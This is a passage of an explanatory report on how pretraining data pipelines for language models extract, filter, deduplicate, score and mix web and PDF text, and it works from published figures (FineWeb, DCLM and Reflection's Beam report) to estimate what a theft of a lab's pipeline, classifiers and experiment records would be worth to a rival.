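# Pretraining data pipelines and what their theft would transfer

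## What a data pipeline does and what could be stolen from it

A pretraining data pipeline is the software that turns raw web pages, documents and computer code into the text used to train a large language model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a corpus of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Recent corpora contain tens of trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model to follow instructions or use tools, but much of its knowledge comes from pretraining.

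Most of the text comes from the web. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save copies. Large-scale crawling takes money and expertise, so many other developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive held 100 snapshots, totaling petabytes of data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used 96 of them to build FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

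Raw web pages are full of menus, advertising, gibberish and copies of other pages, which can make a model worse, but a filter that is too strict leaves too little to train on. How strictly a developer filters can have a huge effect on the finished model, and companies often treat their methods as "closely guarded trade secrets".

The work usually falls into six steps:

1. Collect web pages, documents and code.
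2. Extract the readable text from each page's HTML, the markup that controls its layout in a browser.
3. Filter out bad pages with simple rules, such as a minimum length.
4. Deduplicate, which means removing exact or near copies.
5. Score what remains with a quality classifier, a small model that rates documents. Its training examples often come from a judge model, a large language model that engineers have prompted to grade a sample.
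6. Mix: decide what share of the training tokens each source or topic should supply, and which documents the model should see more than once.

Hugging Face did most of its filtering of FineWeb before removing duplicates, but other developers remove duplicates first.

### One corpus, step by step

Few developers publish how much text each step of their pipeline removes. The AI company Reflection did so for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) released on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that began with 245 billion raw HTML pages, some from a selected part of Common Crawl and some from third-party providers. Reflection extracted the text with its own parser. It then computed a hash of each text, a short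 fingerprint that is the same for identical documents, and kept one document per hash. These steps removed about 60% of the pages, leaving 97 billion documents.

Next, Reflection sorted the documents by subject. Small classifiers picked out mathematics, code and STEM (science and engineering) in that order, and a language detector split the rest into English and non-English. The non-English part went through a similar process separately, and the token counts leave it out. For the other four groups, in trillions of tokens, they are:

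| Web text | After sorting | After removing near copies | After rules | After quality classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Other English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 |

About 9 percent of the tokens left after removing exact copies survive the later steps. Removing near copies eliminates about half of them, rules remove 63 percent of what is left, and classifiers remove half of the rest. Ordinary English pages lose 93 percent of their tokens, while mathematics loses only 65 percent, partly because Reflection applied no quality classifier to mathematics.

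Mixing changed the composition of the data further. Reflection added code from repositories, text from PDF files and the non-English pages, which brought the corpus to 13.7 trillion unique tokens. It then repeated some sources more than others to reach the 23.8 trillion tokens that Beam trained on. Ordinary English made up 91 percent of the web tokens in the table's first column, but English web text supplied 35 percent of the training tokens in the final mixture, slightly less than code.

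Reflection discloses much more than most companies do, and a competent team could copy its plan, but not its corpus. The details it leaves out are a reasonable first list of what a thief would want. Reflection defines about forty signals that it computed for each web page, such as the share of words in capitals, but does not list the final rules it built from them. It says the prompts for its judge models were handwritten but does not print them. The parser is proprietary, and the best classifier is in-house. Turing Post also noted that the release as a whole included tools for deploying and customizing Beam but not the complete pretraining process.

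### The files and their sizes

Open projects publish the same kinds of files that labs keep private, so we can estimate the size of each private file.

- The code. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, give as an example of a large secret a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. That is probably a few megabytes. Single parts can be tiny. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text from FineWeb, and the scripts that train and run its classifier, in Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier*, take 2 to 4 kilobytes each.
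- Thresholds. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics about web pages, derived 16 candidate rules and kept three. One of the three drops any page on which 12 percent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. The result of all that testing fits in a text message.
- Judge prompts. The one behind FineWeb-Edu is about a page long.
- Labels, meaning the grades that a judge model gave to sample documents. FineWeb-Edu needed 460,000 of them, on a scale from 0 to 5. A list of that many page addresses and scores takes some tens of megabytes, and more if it includes the pages themselves.
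- Classifier weights. Hugging Face stores the FineWeb-Edu classifier in 438 megabytes, next to a text file with the prompt. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, another open corpus, is a single file of 2.39 gigabytes in mlfoundations' *fasttext-oh-eli5*; mlfoundations scored every document with it and kept those above a chosen percentile.
- Tools for sorting by topic. In August 2026 the open project Marin (2026) published a set of 5,000 cluster centers, which group documents by similarity, and a lookup table that assigns each cluster to one of 40 broad subjects.
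- The mixture table. Beam's published one has five rows. A working version would presumably list every source, and would still be a matter of kilobytes.
- Experiment records. These are mostly scores and notes, so megabytes at most, but they are the costliest thing here per byte. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models for their ablations, experiments that compare otherwise identical models trained on data differing in one choice. They estimate the bill at 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.
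- The finished corpus. The 15 trillion tokens of Hugging Face's *FineWeb* take up 44 terabytes of disk. At the same rate Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens would need about 40.

Everything except the corpus would fit on a memory stick. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, those three gigabytes would take 24 seconds to copy. The 44-terabyte corpus would take about four days, which would give a security team a much better chance of noticing.

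The corpus and the recipe would also be useful to a thief in different ways. (A recipe here means a description of the pipeline's steps and settings, with the small models that go with them.) Someone who took the finished corpus could start training at once without knowing how the lab made it. Reflection even freezes its corpus before training into one artifact, with every sequence in its final order, so a thief would need to take only that. A thief with the recipe could run it again on the next year's web pages, but one with only the corpus would have no way to process them to the same standard.

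Experiment records reveal more than a pipeline's final settings because they include the failures. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, expected that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once would help, but it had almost no benefit. A thief could learn the current method from the final settings, but knowing what failed would also save some of the computing needed to improve on it.

### Why a pipeline counts as know-how

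RAND's study is the most careful attempt so far to say what kind of asset this is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance or other desirable qualities of AI systems. Their examples include new ways of cleaning or curating data at scale and whole pipelines for cleaning and filtering. They exclude raw datasets and the weights of trained models. They also exclude general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

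Most of the list above counts as know-how, and the raw crawl clearly does not. Classifier weights and labels are harder to place because, formally, they are weights and data. In practice, a small quality classifier encodes what the lab considers good text, is copied along with the code, and makes the code much more useful, so it makes more sense to count it as know-how.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe six properties of an insight. Four affect how hard the insight is to protect: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can observe it. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much an adversary would want it.

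RAND's rule of thumb is that small, simple ideas are harder to secure, because one person can memorize them, and that big engineering systems are harder to steal. A pipeline is a big system that contains many small ideas. A thief would have to copy files to take all of it, but could learn the three best thresholds or the gist of a prompt in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation, or a glance at a screen, can be enough for some insights.

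Many people within a company probably have access to its data pipeline. At Reflection, every proposed change to the data mixture has to pass through the same series of test runs as changes to the model, and engineers rerun the deduplication regularly as new data comes in. Working this way would be hard if only a handful of people could see the pipeline. The same recipe also exists as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads, and each form is open to a different kind of theft.

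Observability is the one property that clearly favors the lab. Anyone can download Beam, but nobody can easily tell from its parameters which pages Reflection discarded or where it set a cutoff. Outsiders learn these details mainly when the company publishes them.

A data pipeline looks highly transferable because its filters act on text before training, and the same cleaned text can train models of quite different designs. Some settings, however, depend on scale. When Reflection divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers, keeping the top three worked best for its smallest test models, and keeping the top six worked best for its largest. A thief who copied the number of tiers without the reasoning behind it, and trained a model of another size, could get worse results than the lab did.

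How long a method stays valuable is harder to judge, because it depends on how soon a better one appears and how soon someone else finds the same one. Reflection's in-house classifier outperformed two widely used open ones from 2024, which suggests that a good filter can lose its lead in about two years. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That estimate covers all algorithmic progress, so it is only weak evidence about data methods, but it is a reason to doubt that any one recipe stays ahead for long.

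### Measuring what a theft would add

The value of a stolen pipeline depends on what the thief could have built without it. Suppose three teams with equal skill and computing power each prepare a corpus and train the same model on it.

- Team A uses the best published recipe and public crawls. Its corpus is the public baseline, the best that anyone could build today from published code and public data.
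- Team B uses a lab's stolen recipe, including the small classifiers, and the same public crawls.
- Team C is the lab itself, with its recipe, all its data and its own large models for grading and rewriting text.

The theft adds B minus A but cannot supply C minus B, which includes Beam's purchased crawls. It also includes the licensed part of the training data for MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft (2026) trained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written text.

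Compute efficiency is a convenient unit. It is the computing a baseline would need to reach a given loss (a measure of error in predicting text), divided by the computing the changed recipe used. Because this is a ratio, the subtraction becomes a division. In an invented example, if B's corpus had a compute efficiency of 1.3 relative to A's, and C's had 2, the theft would have multiplied the thief's compute efficiency by 1.3, and the lab's would still be about 1.5 times as high as the thief's.

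The split is imperfect. A parser that the lab tuned for licensed textbooks is useless to team B, which has no such books, so its value is counted in the gap between B and C even though B has the parser. A real thief with its own private library would get more from the same files. Each detailed publication, including Beam's, also raises the baseline, A, and so lowers the value of stealing a similar recipe, even if security doesn't improve.

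Even a modest gap between A and B can matter for security, because the thief benefits from it repeatedly. A stolen file of model weights gives its holder a working system immediately, but only that system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the benefit of an insight a "generative advantage", meaning that its holder can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own infrastructure. A better way of choosing data would improve every model the thief trained until public methods caught up.

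This holds only for someone who can already train large models. Applying the FineWeb-Edu classifier to FineWeb took Penedo and colleagues 6,000 hours on H100 chips, and a full pretraining run takes far more computing time. A criminal group without a data center could make little direct use of a copy of the pipeline, but it could sell the copy to someone with more resources, as the RAND study points out.

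## How pipeline choices are tested and what they are worth

Measuring the gap between teams A and B requires training a model on each corpus and comparing the models. Labs choose their filters the same way, because reading documents is a poor guide to their value for training. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024), the project behind DCLM-Baseline, found that human quality judgments were of only limited value in identifying good training text.

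### Training small models to judge data

The ablations behind FineWeb in 2024 followed what is still the basic procedure. To test a new filter, Penedo and colleagues did the following:

1. They made two versions of the corpus, with and without the filter. Both versions kept every step that the team had already adopted.
2. They drew two random samples of equal size from each version.
3. They trained one model on each sample, starting from different random parameters (a different "seed").
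4. They ran the same benchmarks on all four models and compared the two averages.

Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and the same architecture. Filter tests used about 28 billion tokens, while some deduplication tests used 350 billion. The program used 80,000 H100 hours, which averages roughly 1,100 per model.

Small models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so Penedo and colleagues picked tests on which models of this size beat chance, improved steadily during training, and scored about the same when trained on different samples of one corpus. This makes the results more reliable, but it leaves untested whether a filter helps with tasks that are too hard for a small model.

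Li and colleagues turned the procedure into a public competition, DCLM. Entrants choose training data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which comes from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023. They then train a model with fixed code and settings and test it on 53 tasks. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own and checked, for ten ways of selecting data, whether small models gave the same answers as large ones:

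| Model parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per run | Correlation with scores at 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |

A test with the 1.4-billion-parameter model costs about a fifteenth as much as one at full size, and its results correlate closely with the full-size results. Li and colleagues call these figures rank correlations but label them Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves rather than their order. A high correlation across ten methods can still hide a change in the order of two methods with similar scores.

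*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such swaps happen by training 1,050 models across 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds. When two corpora were compared using models of 150 million parameters, the one that did better was also better at 1 billion parameters about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Scores for 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, which is as large as many of the differences a data team cares about.

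Training settings can also change which corpus performs better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM's corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM's version gave better results at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Li and colleagues had reported that gains from better data were largely independent of such settings. Both findings could be right, since a change of learning rate is probably less likely to reverse a big difference between corpora than a small one. But much of the work on a mature pipeline involves small differences.

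Wang and colleagues suggest a simple fix, training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 recipes, this raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter models and carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95.

### Converting a lower loss into computing saved

A gain of two points on a benchmark doesn't tell a lab how much computing it has saved. Reflection therefore works from the loss on held-out text. It trains its baseline recipe at several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those that the model uses for any one token), and fits a curve to the results:

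L = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. As compute grows without limit, the loss falls toward the constant c. The constant a sets the scale, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls.

Reflection then trains the changed recipe with computing C and records its loss L. Solving the baseline's equation for computing gives the amount that the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss, ((L − c)/a)^(1/b). Dividing by what the changed recipe used gives its compute efficiency:

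CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

In an example with invented numbers, the floor is 1.9, and a new filter lowers the loss from the baseline's 2.9 to 2.87 with the same amount of computing. The gap above the floor shrinks by 3 percent, from 1.00 to 0.97. If b is −0.1, the compute efficiency is 0.97^(−10), or about 1.36. The total loss falls by only 1 percent, but the baseline would need about 36 percent more computing to reach 2.87.

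The answer is very sensitive to b. At −0.05, the same cut would be worth 1.84 times the computing. The value of −0.1 is realistic at least for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted −0.093 to a modern design.

Reflection treats any change in compute efficiency of 5 percent or less as noise from seeds and sampling. In the example above, a 5 percent gain would shrink the gap by only half a percent, so the threshold is not especially strict. A change also has to help reliably across model sizes without making training unstable or hurting benchmark scores. Occasionally, Reflection trains a model at the next size up with many proposed changes combined, to see whether they interfere with one another.

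Small tests can also mislead if they have too much fresh data. Beam was trained on its code data 2.3 times on average, because Reflection had 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code and wanted 8.4 trillion. A test one hundredth as long would need only 84 billion tokens of code and could draw them from the full pool without repeats. A very strict filter would then look better than it should, because the test would never run short of good text. Reflection avoids this by shrinking each source in proportion, so the short test gets about 36 billion unique tokens of code and repeats them 2.3 times on average, as in the final run.

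All these figures depend on the text used to measure the loss. Reflection fits a separate curve for each validation set, and a filter that helps on ordinary web pages may not help on code.

### Gains from single steps and whole pipelines

On general web text, Reflection's in-house quality classifier had a compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to DCLM's, about the same as in the invented example. Repeating better pages more often added roughly 10 percent over sampling evenly. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method that selects documents by how they activate neurons in a small existing model, and reports average gains of 1.27 to 2.42 times over a range of baselines. Because the method selects data for chosen tasks, the gains for a general-purpose corpus are probably smaller.

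Multiplying such numbers would probably overstate the value of a whole pipeline. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to model design and training one at a time, and the product of the separate gains was 21.7, while the changes together gave a gain of 7.9. They did not test data changes this way, but the gains from a classifier and a rule that remove many of the same bad pages would presumably overlap too.

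Whole-pipeline comparisons avoid this problem. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The previous best model with open training data, MAP-Neo, scored 6.6 points lower, and the new model took 40 percent less computing to train. Not all of this gain came from web filtering, because the two teams trained their models differently, and Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics and used a richer mixture near the end of training.

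Controlled runs are better evidence of what a pipeline is worth. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on a core set of 22 tasks. A model of the same size trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. On those tasks, switching from FineWeb-Edu's pipeline, another good one from the same year, to DCLM's would raise the score more than doubling the training compute.

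The public baseline has risen since then. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three runs in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The average score over ten tasks was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC. That spread is larger than the gain from the paper's proposed architectural change. But all three corpora are public, so a thief would already have access to the best one.

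### How much of AI progress comes from data

Estimates of data's overall share differ widely. The eight-month halving time that RAND cites implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could explain to two changes: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data. They ran no experiments on data selection. Instead, they took an estimate of at most 3 times from the literature, called it highly uncertain and left it out of their total. A factor of 3 is about 11 percent of 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

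In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOPs, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined reduction.

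Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their period excludes the switch to transformers, the biggest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. They also tuned the balance between model size and data for every combination, which removes the second-biggest item. The two studies also use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on one fixed kind of text, while Patel and Han use ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. A model trained on a corpus full of textbook-like pages could do much better on those questions without predicting ordinary web text any better.

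Neither result establishes what happens at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated a long way. Patel and Han's largest runs used half the compute of the smallest runs in DCLM, and they warn that careful selection may matter less for big models. Their two factors also overlap. Multiplied together they give 44, but moving from the 2019 model and corpus to the 2025 ones gave a factor of only about 15.

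The case that data is behind most progress at the big labs is mostly circumstantial. The researcher Beren Millidge argues from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few recent changes to algorithms had a massive impact and that better data dwarfs most of them. Anson Ho finds this plausible in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is that improvements in software of all kinds, including data, cut the computing needed by about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho finds synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, the most persuasive evidence, but he is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up". Gains from synthetic data and distillation would be hard to steal as code, because they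 depend on having the larger model.

Patel and Han's annual rate may be the most useful of these figures for judging what a theft would be worth. Public corpora improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. If private pipelines improve at the same rate and a lab is one year ahead of the public, stealing its recipe would help a thief roughly as much as having 1.5 times the computing power. For a two-year lead, the figure would be 2.3. This is a rough guess from small models, and nobody outside the labs knows how long the lead is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes improvements in compute efficiency about equally to firm-specific factors and to progress shared across the industry. This suggests that private advantages are real, but the firm-specific half includes much more than data.

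### What experiment records are worth to a thief

A lab's experiment records show why it chose its settings. From the final configuration, a thief would learn that Reflection kept the top nine quality tiers of English web text. The records would show that six tiers had worked best in the largest tests, and that Reflection made a judgment call to keep nine because its final run was much longer than any of those tests.

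Records of failures can save even more work. When removing duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots gave disappointing results, Penedo and colleagues trained two more models to find out why. In one old snapshot, the 10 percent of text they had kept was worse than the 90 percent they had removed. They then tried several gentler versions, but none beat the simpler method of removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. Penedo and colleagues published these results, but a company would usually have no reason to publish its own.

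However, the records cover one lab's models. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that some of the conclusions would reverse under another team's learning rate. Each test result also depends on the rest of the pipeline at the time, so a filter that failed because an older rule already caught the same pages might work well for someone without that rule. Public records are also available as a starting point. Magnusson and colleagues released all of their models and corpora, and Penedo and colleagues released the models from their ablations.

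A well-equipped rival could also rerun the experiments. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 chips for a little under four weeks, or about 4 million chip-hours. FineWeb's entire set of ablations took 2 percent as many chip-hours, on older and slower chips. Some questions take more compute to answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used over 250,000 H100 hours to study just two ways of stretching a fixed corpus, repeating it and paraphrasing it, and only with small and medium-sized models. That is still only about 6 percent of Beam's chip-hours.

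The argument that tests take little computing is weaker for the biggest ones. Training compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. If Reflection's 6-billion-parameter tests used the same ratio as Beam, each took about 7 percent of the compute of Beam's final run, and fifteen would have taken about as much as that run. Results at that size are probably the most valuable part of the records, especially to a team that has enough chips for one large training run but not for many trials beforehand.

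## Extracting text from pages and filtering it by rules

An extractor, or parser, is the program that takes the readable text out of a page's HTML. It can keep too much, which fills the corpus with menus, or too little, which loses parts of the article. Tables, equations and code are the most easily damaged because their meaning depends on layout. A table whose columns have run together becomes a string of words and numbers, and Python code that has lost its indentation will not run.

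Developers also disagree about what to keep. *ReScraper* (2026), which combines extraction and cleaning, has its judge model treat user comments as main content on forum pages. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which filters text line by line, lists programming code as low-quality content, alongside menus and copyright notices. Filtering out code would be a poor choice for a coding model like Beam.

### Ready-made text and better extractors

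Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in both WARC and WET files. The WARC files hold what the web server sent, including the full HTML, while the WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl extracted with a simple converter. Early open corpora such as C4 and RedPajama started from WET files, which save a lot of work but keep many of the pages' navigation menus.

Two teams have measured what this costs. Li and colleagues extracted text in three ways, applied the same rules to each version and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results. Their CORE score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect model. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, ran a similar test with 1-billion-parameter models and nine benchmarks. The two columns use different scales:

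| Source of the text | Li and colleagues, CORE | Gowtham and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|
| jusText | – | 44.7 |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 44.3 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 44.0 |
| WET files | 20.7 | 40.6 |

Training on WET text lowers scores by roughly 3.5 to 4 points in both tests. Penedo and colleagues also trained a clearly better model on text extracted with trafilatura than on text from WET files.

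The three better extractors are all free and use hand-written rules. JusText, for example, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, links and share of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Li and colleagues chose Resiliparse because it uses simpler rules and runs about eight times as fast as trafilatura.

On general benchmarks, the differences between these three extractors may be mostly noise. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, trained three models on resiliparse text and three on trafilatura text, and the averages differed by only 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. But the choice of extractor strongly affects which pages pass DCLM's filters. Only 39 percent of the pages that passed did so under more than one extractor. Pooling the pages that passed gave up to 71 percent more text than DCLM's own pipeline,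 or 58 percent after another round of deduplication, with similar benchmark scores. Loosening DCLM's quality threshold to get about as much text gave a lower MMLU score than pooling did, 47.4 against 50.8. A lab running short of good web text could therefore gain a lot by using all three extractors, which are free.

The choice of extractor matters much more for tables. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on data in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about tables. The model trained on resiliparse text scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText, which usually drops tables altogether. For code the differences were smaller, but jusText again did worst, probably because code contains few stop words.

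### Extraction with a model

*news-crawler-LM* (2026) points out that hand-written rules need frequent updates as websites change, and that running a large language model on every page costs too much. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise. Its extractor, MinerU-HTML, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that labels each block in a simplified version of the page as "main" or "other". A separate program then copies the main blocks from the original HTML, so the model cannot invent text.

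Even a model this small would be expensive to run on the roughly 300 billion pages in Common Crawl. But most websites build their pages from templates, so Ma and colleagues group pages with the same structure, run the model on one page from each group, and turn its labels into rules for the rest. They estimate that the model needs to run on only 0.4 percent of pages.

On 545 pages rich in code, formulas and tables, MinerU-HTML came much closer to human transcriptions than the older tools. Its similarity score for code was 0.91, versus 0.13 for trafilatura and 0.06 for resiliparse. On an older set of benchmarks for extracting main text, it led trafilatura only narrowly, 0.80 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues also processed the same two snapshots with MinerU-HTML and with trafilatura, applied identical filters, and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 62 billion tokens of each. The MinerU-HTML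 version scored 1.08 points higher across 13 benchmarks.

An extractor that preserves a page's structure poorly can still produce useful training text. Resiliparse scored 0.02 for preserving the structure of tables in the tests by Ma and colleagues, yet in the experiments by Li, Gardner and colleagues, the model trained on its output was by far the best at answering questions about tables. Resiliparse puts only spaces between table cells, which counts as a failure when the target is a formatted table, but the cells may still be there for a model to learn from.

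A gain at this stage can also largely disappear later. In *FLUX* (2026), Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues report that their earlier pipeline, Blu-WERP, beat DCLM's when models were trained on text straight from the parser, but lost most of that lead once both pipelines had applied their rules. They attribute this to Blu-WERP's rules discarding too many whole documents.

Reflection says that Beam's proprietary parser preserves mathematics and code that open parsers often corrupt or drop. This fits the results above, but Reflection reports no comparison with any open parser. Some public extractors are also made specifically for mathematics, so it is hard to say how far ahead Reflection's parser is.

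### Reading PDFs

PDF files are harder to process than web pages. A PDF records where to put marks on a page, often without saying which marks form a table or in what order to read the columns, and a scanned document may contain nothing but images. Reflection says that PDFs make up a large fraction of its training corpus. It processes them in four steps:

1. Render. Ordinary processors check each file and turn its pages into images.
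2. Transcribe. A vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text, writes out each page as HTML, including tables and equations. Batches mix pages from many documents to keep the graphics chips busy.
3. Filter. Detectors look for pages that the model transcribed badly or that were not worth transcribing.
4. Reassemble. The pipeline converts the remaining pages to a simpler format, removes headers and footers, and joins the pages in order.

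Models that read images sometimes repeat the same line or count upwards indefinitely, especially when a page is blank or blurred. Repetitive text compresses very well, so a simple compression test catches some of these failures, but it can also flag legitimate tables with similar rows. Reflection therefore combines nine basic measures, such as the longest run of identical lines, and weighs them differently for different kinds of content. The detector finds 92 percent of pages with repetition and 99.3 percent of the severe cases. About one in ten of the pages it flags is a false alarm, but because few pages contain repetition, it wrongly flags only 0.06 percent of clean pages.

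The blank-page detector checks the page image instead of the transcript, because the model can produce text even from an empty page. Another classifier removes indexes, bare reference lists and other pages with little content. If more than 10 percent of a document's pages contain repetition, Reflection discards the whole document.

Much of the remaining work is routine engineering. Each machine has about a hundred rendering processes feeding eight graphics chips, and the best settings differ between chip models, so Reflection tuned them separately for each model. An image more than 200 times as long as it is wide crashes any batch that includes it, and some images expand to an enormous size when opened. PDFs with many thousands of pages are usually of very poor quality, so the pipeline skips them. It retries a failed page up to three times and discards any document with more than two failed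 pages.

None of these details is a great secret, and few would be worth stealing on their own. Together they probably represent months of work, and they would be hard to pass on in a conversation, whereas a good threshold could be. In Reflection's experiments, better document quality and post-processing improved the model about as much as adding more PDFs did, especially in mathematics and science. Reflection gives no figures, so the gain is hard to compare with others.

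### Rules and their thresholds

After extraction, most pipelines apply simple rules that need little compute, even on billions of documents. Many still use two old sets of rules. One comes from C4, a corpus that Google built from a 2019 snapshot of the web. The other, known as the MassiveWeb or Gopher rules, comes from the web corpus used to train DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists the MassiveWeb rules, which drop pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, too many symbols, too few stop words or too much repetition.

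Such crude tests can remove most of a crawl. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, rules and similar steps removed 76 percent of the web pool, and length limits alone removed about 40 percent.

Penedo and colleagues tested the C4 rules separately, using HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Deleting every line that does not end in a punctuation mark gave the biggest gain of any single rule, but it also removed about 30 percent of all tokens. The other C4 rules together removed only 7 percent and gave a better score than the punctuation rule alone, so Penedo and colleagues kept those and dropped the punctuation rule.

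To find a replacement for C4's punctuation rule that would discard less text, the FineWeb team compared two versions of one 2013 snapshot, one of which they already knew to be worse. For each of their statistics, they plotted the distribution of values in both versions and looked for ranges where the worse version had more pages. Pages on which few lines end in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, so the team chose to remove pages where 12 percent of lines or fewer do. The three rules they eventually kept removed 22 percent of tokens together and worked better than C4's rule.

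A rule can also remove single lines instead of whole documents. Gowtham and colleagues used 530-million-parameter models to compare a standard set of document rules with a version that applied some of the filtering to individual lines. The second version kept 16 percent more text, and models trained on it scored 45.5 instead of 44.2. They were testing their own product, but the result makes sense, since line rules can remove a bad footer and keep the good article above it.

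It is unclear whether pipelines with modern quality classifiers still need rules. Gowtham and colleagues cite Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, which found that dropping the rules for pages a classifier had already selected gave more text and no worse models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gives a reason to keep some rules. DCLM's classifier rated 90 percent of the output from Iocaine, a program that website owners use to feed nonsense to AI crawlers, good enough to keep. In DCLM's actual pipeline, the language detector and the MassiveWeb rules removed all of this output before it reached the classifier.

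### Rules that discard technical text

Designers tuned the standard rules on ordinary prose, so the rules can remove technical pages, which look different. C4 drops any page that contains a curly bracket, a character common in many programming languages. When *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 2,000 pages of real software documentation through standard pipelines, a MassiveWeb rule removed them because of their format.

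To measure the scale of the problem, Reflection applied the MassiveWeb rules, with their usual thresholds, to the mathematics, code and STEM web pages in Beam's final mixture. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13 percent of the unique tokens in Beam's corpus. These counts don't show how much worse Beam would have been without those tokens. Losing them would presumably have hurt, though, because the pages had already passed Reflection's own checks and the corpus repeats its STEM and code text more than twice on average.

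Reflection sorts pages by subject first, so it can avoid the problem by writing separate rules for each subject. These rules remove a much smaller share of STEM text than of ordinary English. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which pages on mathematics, STEM and code skip the rules and go straight to a classifier. Two teams have now published the basic idea, so it is no longer worth stealing, though the rules themselves might be.

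### How Reflection searches for rules

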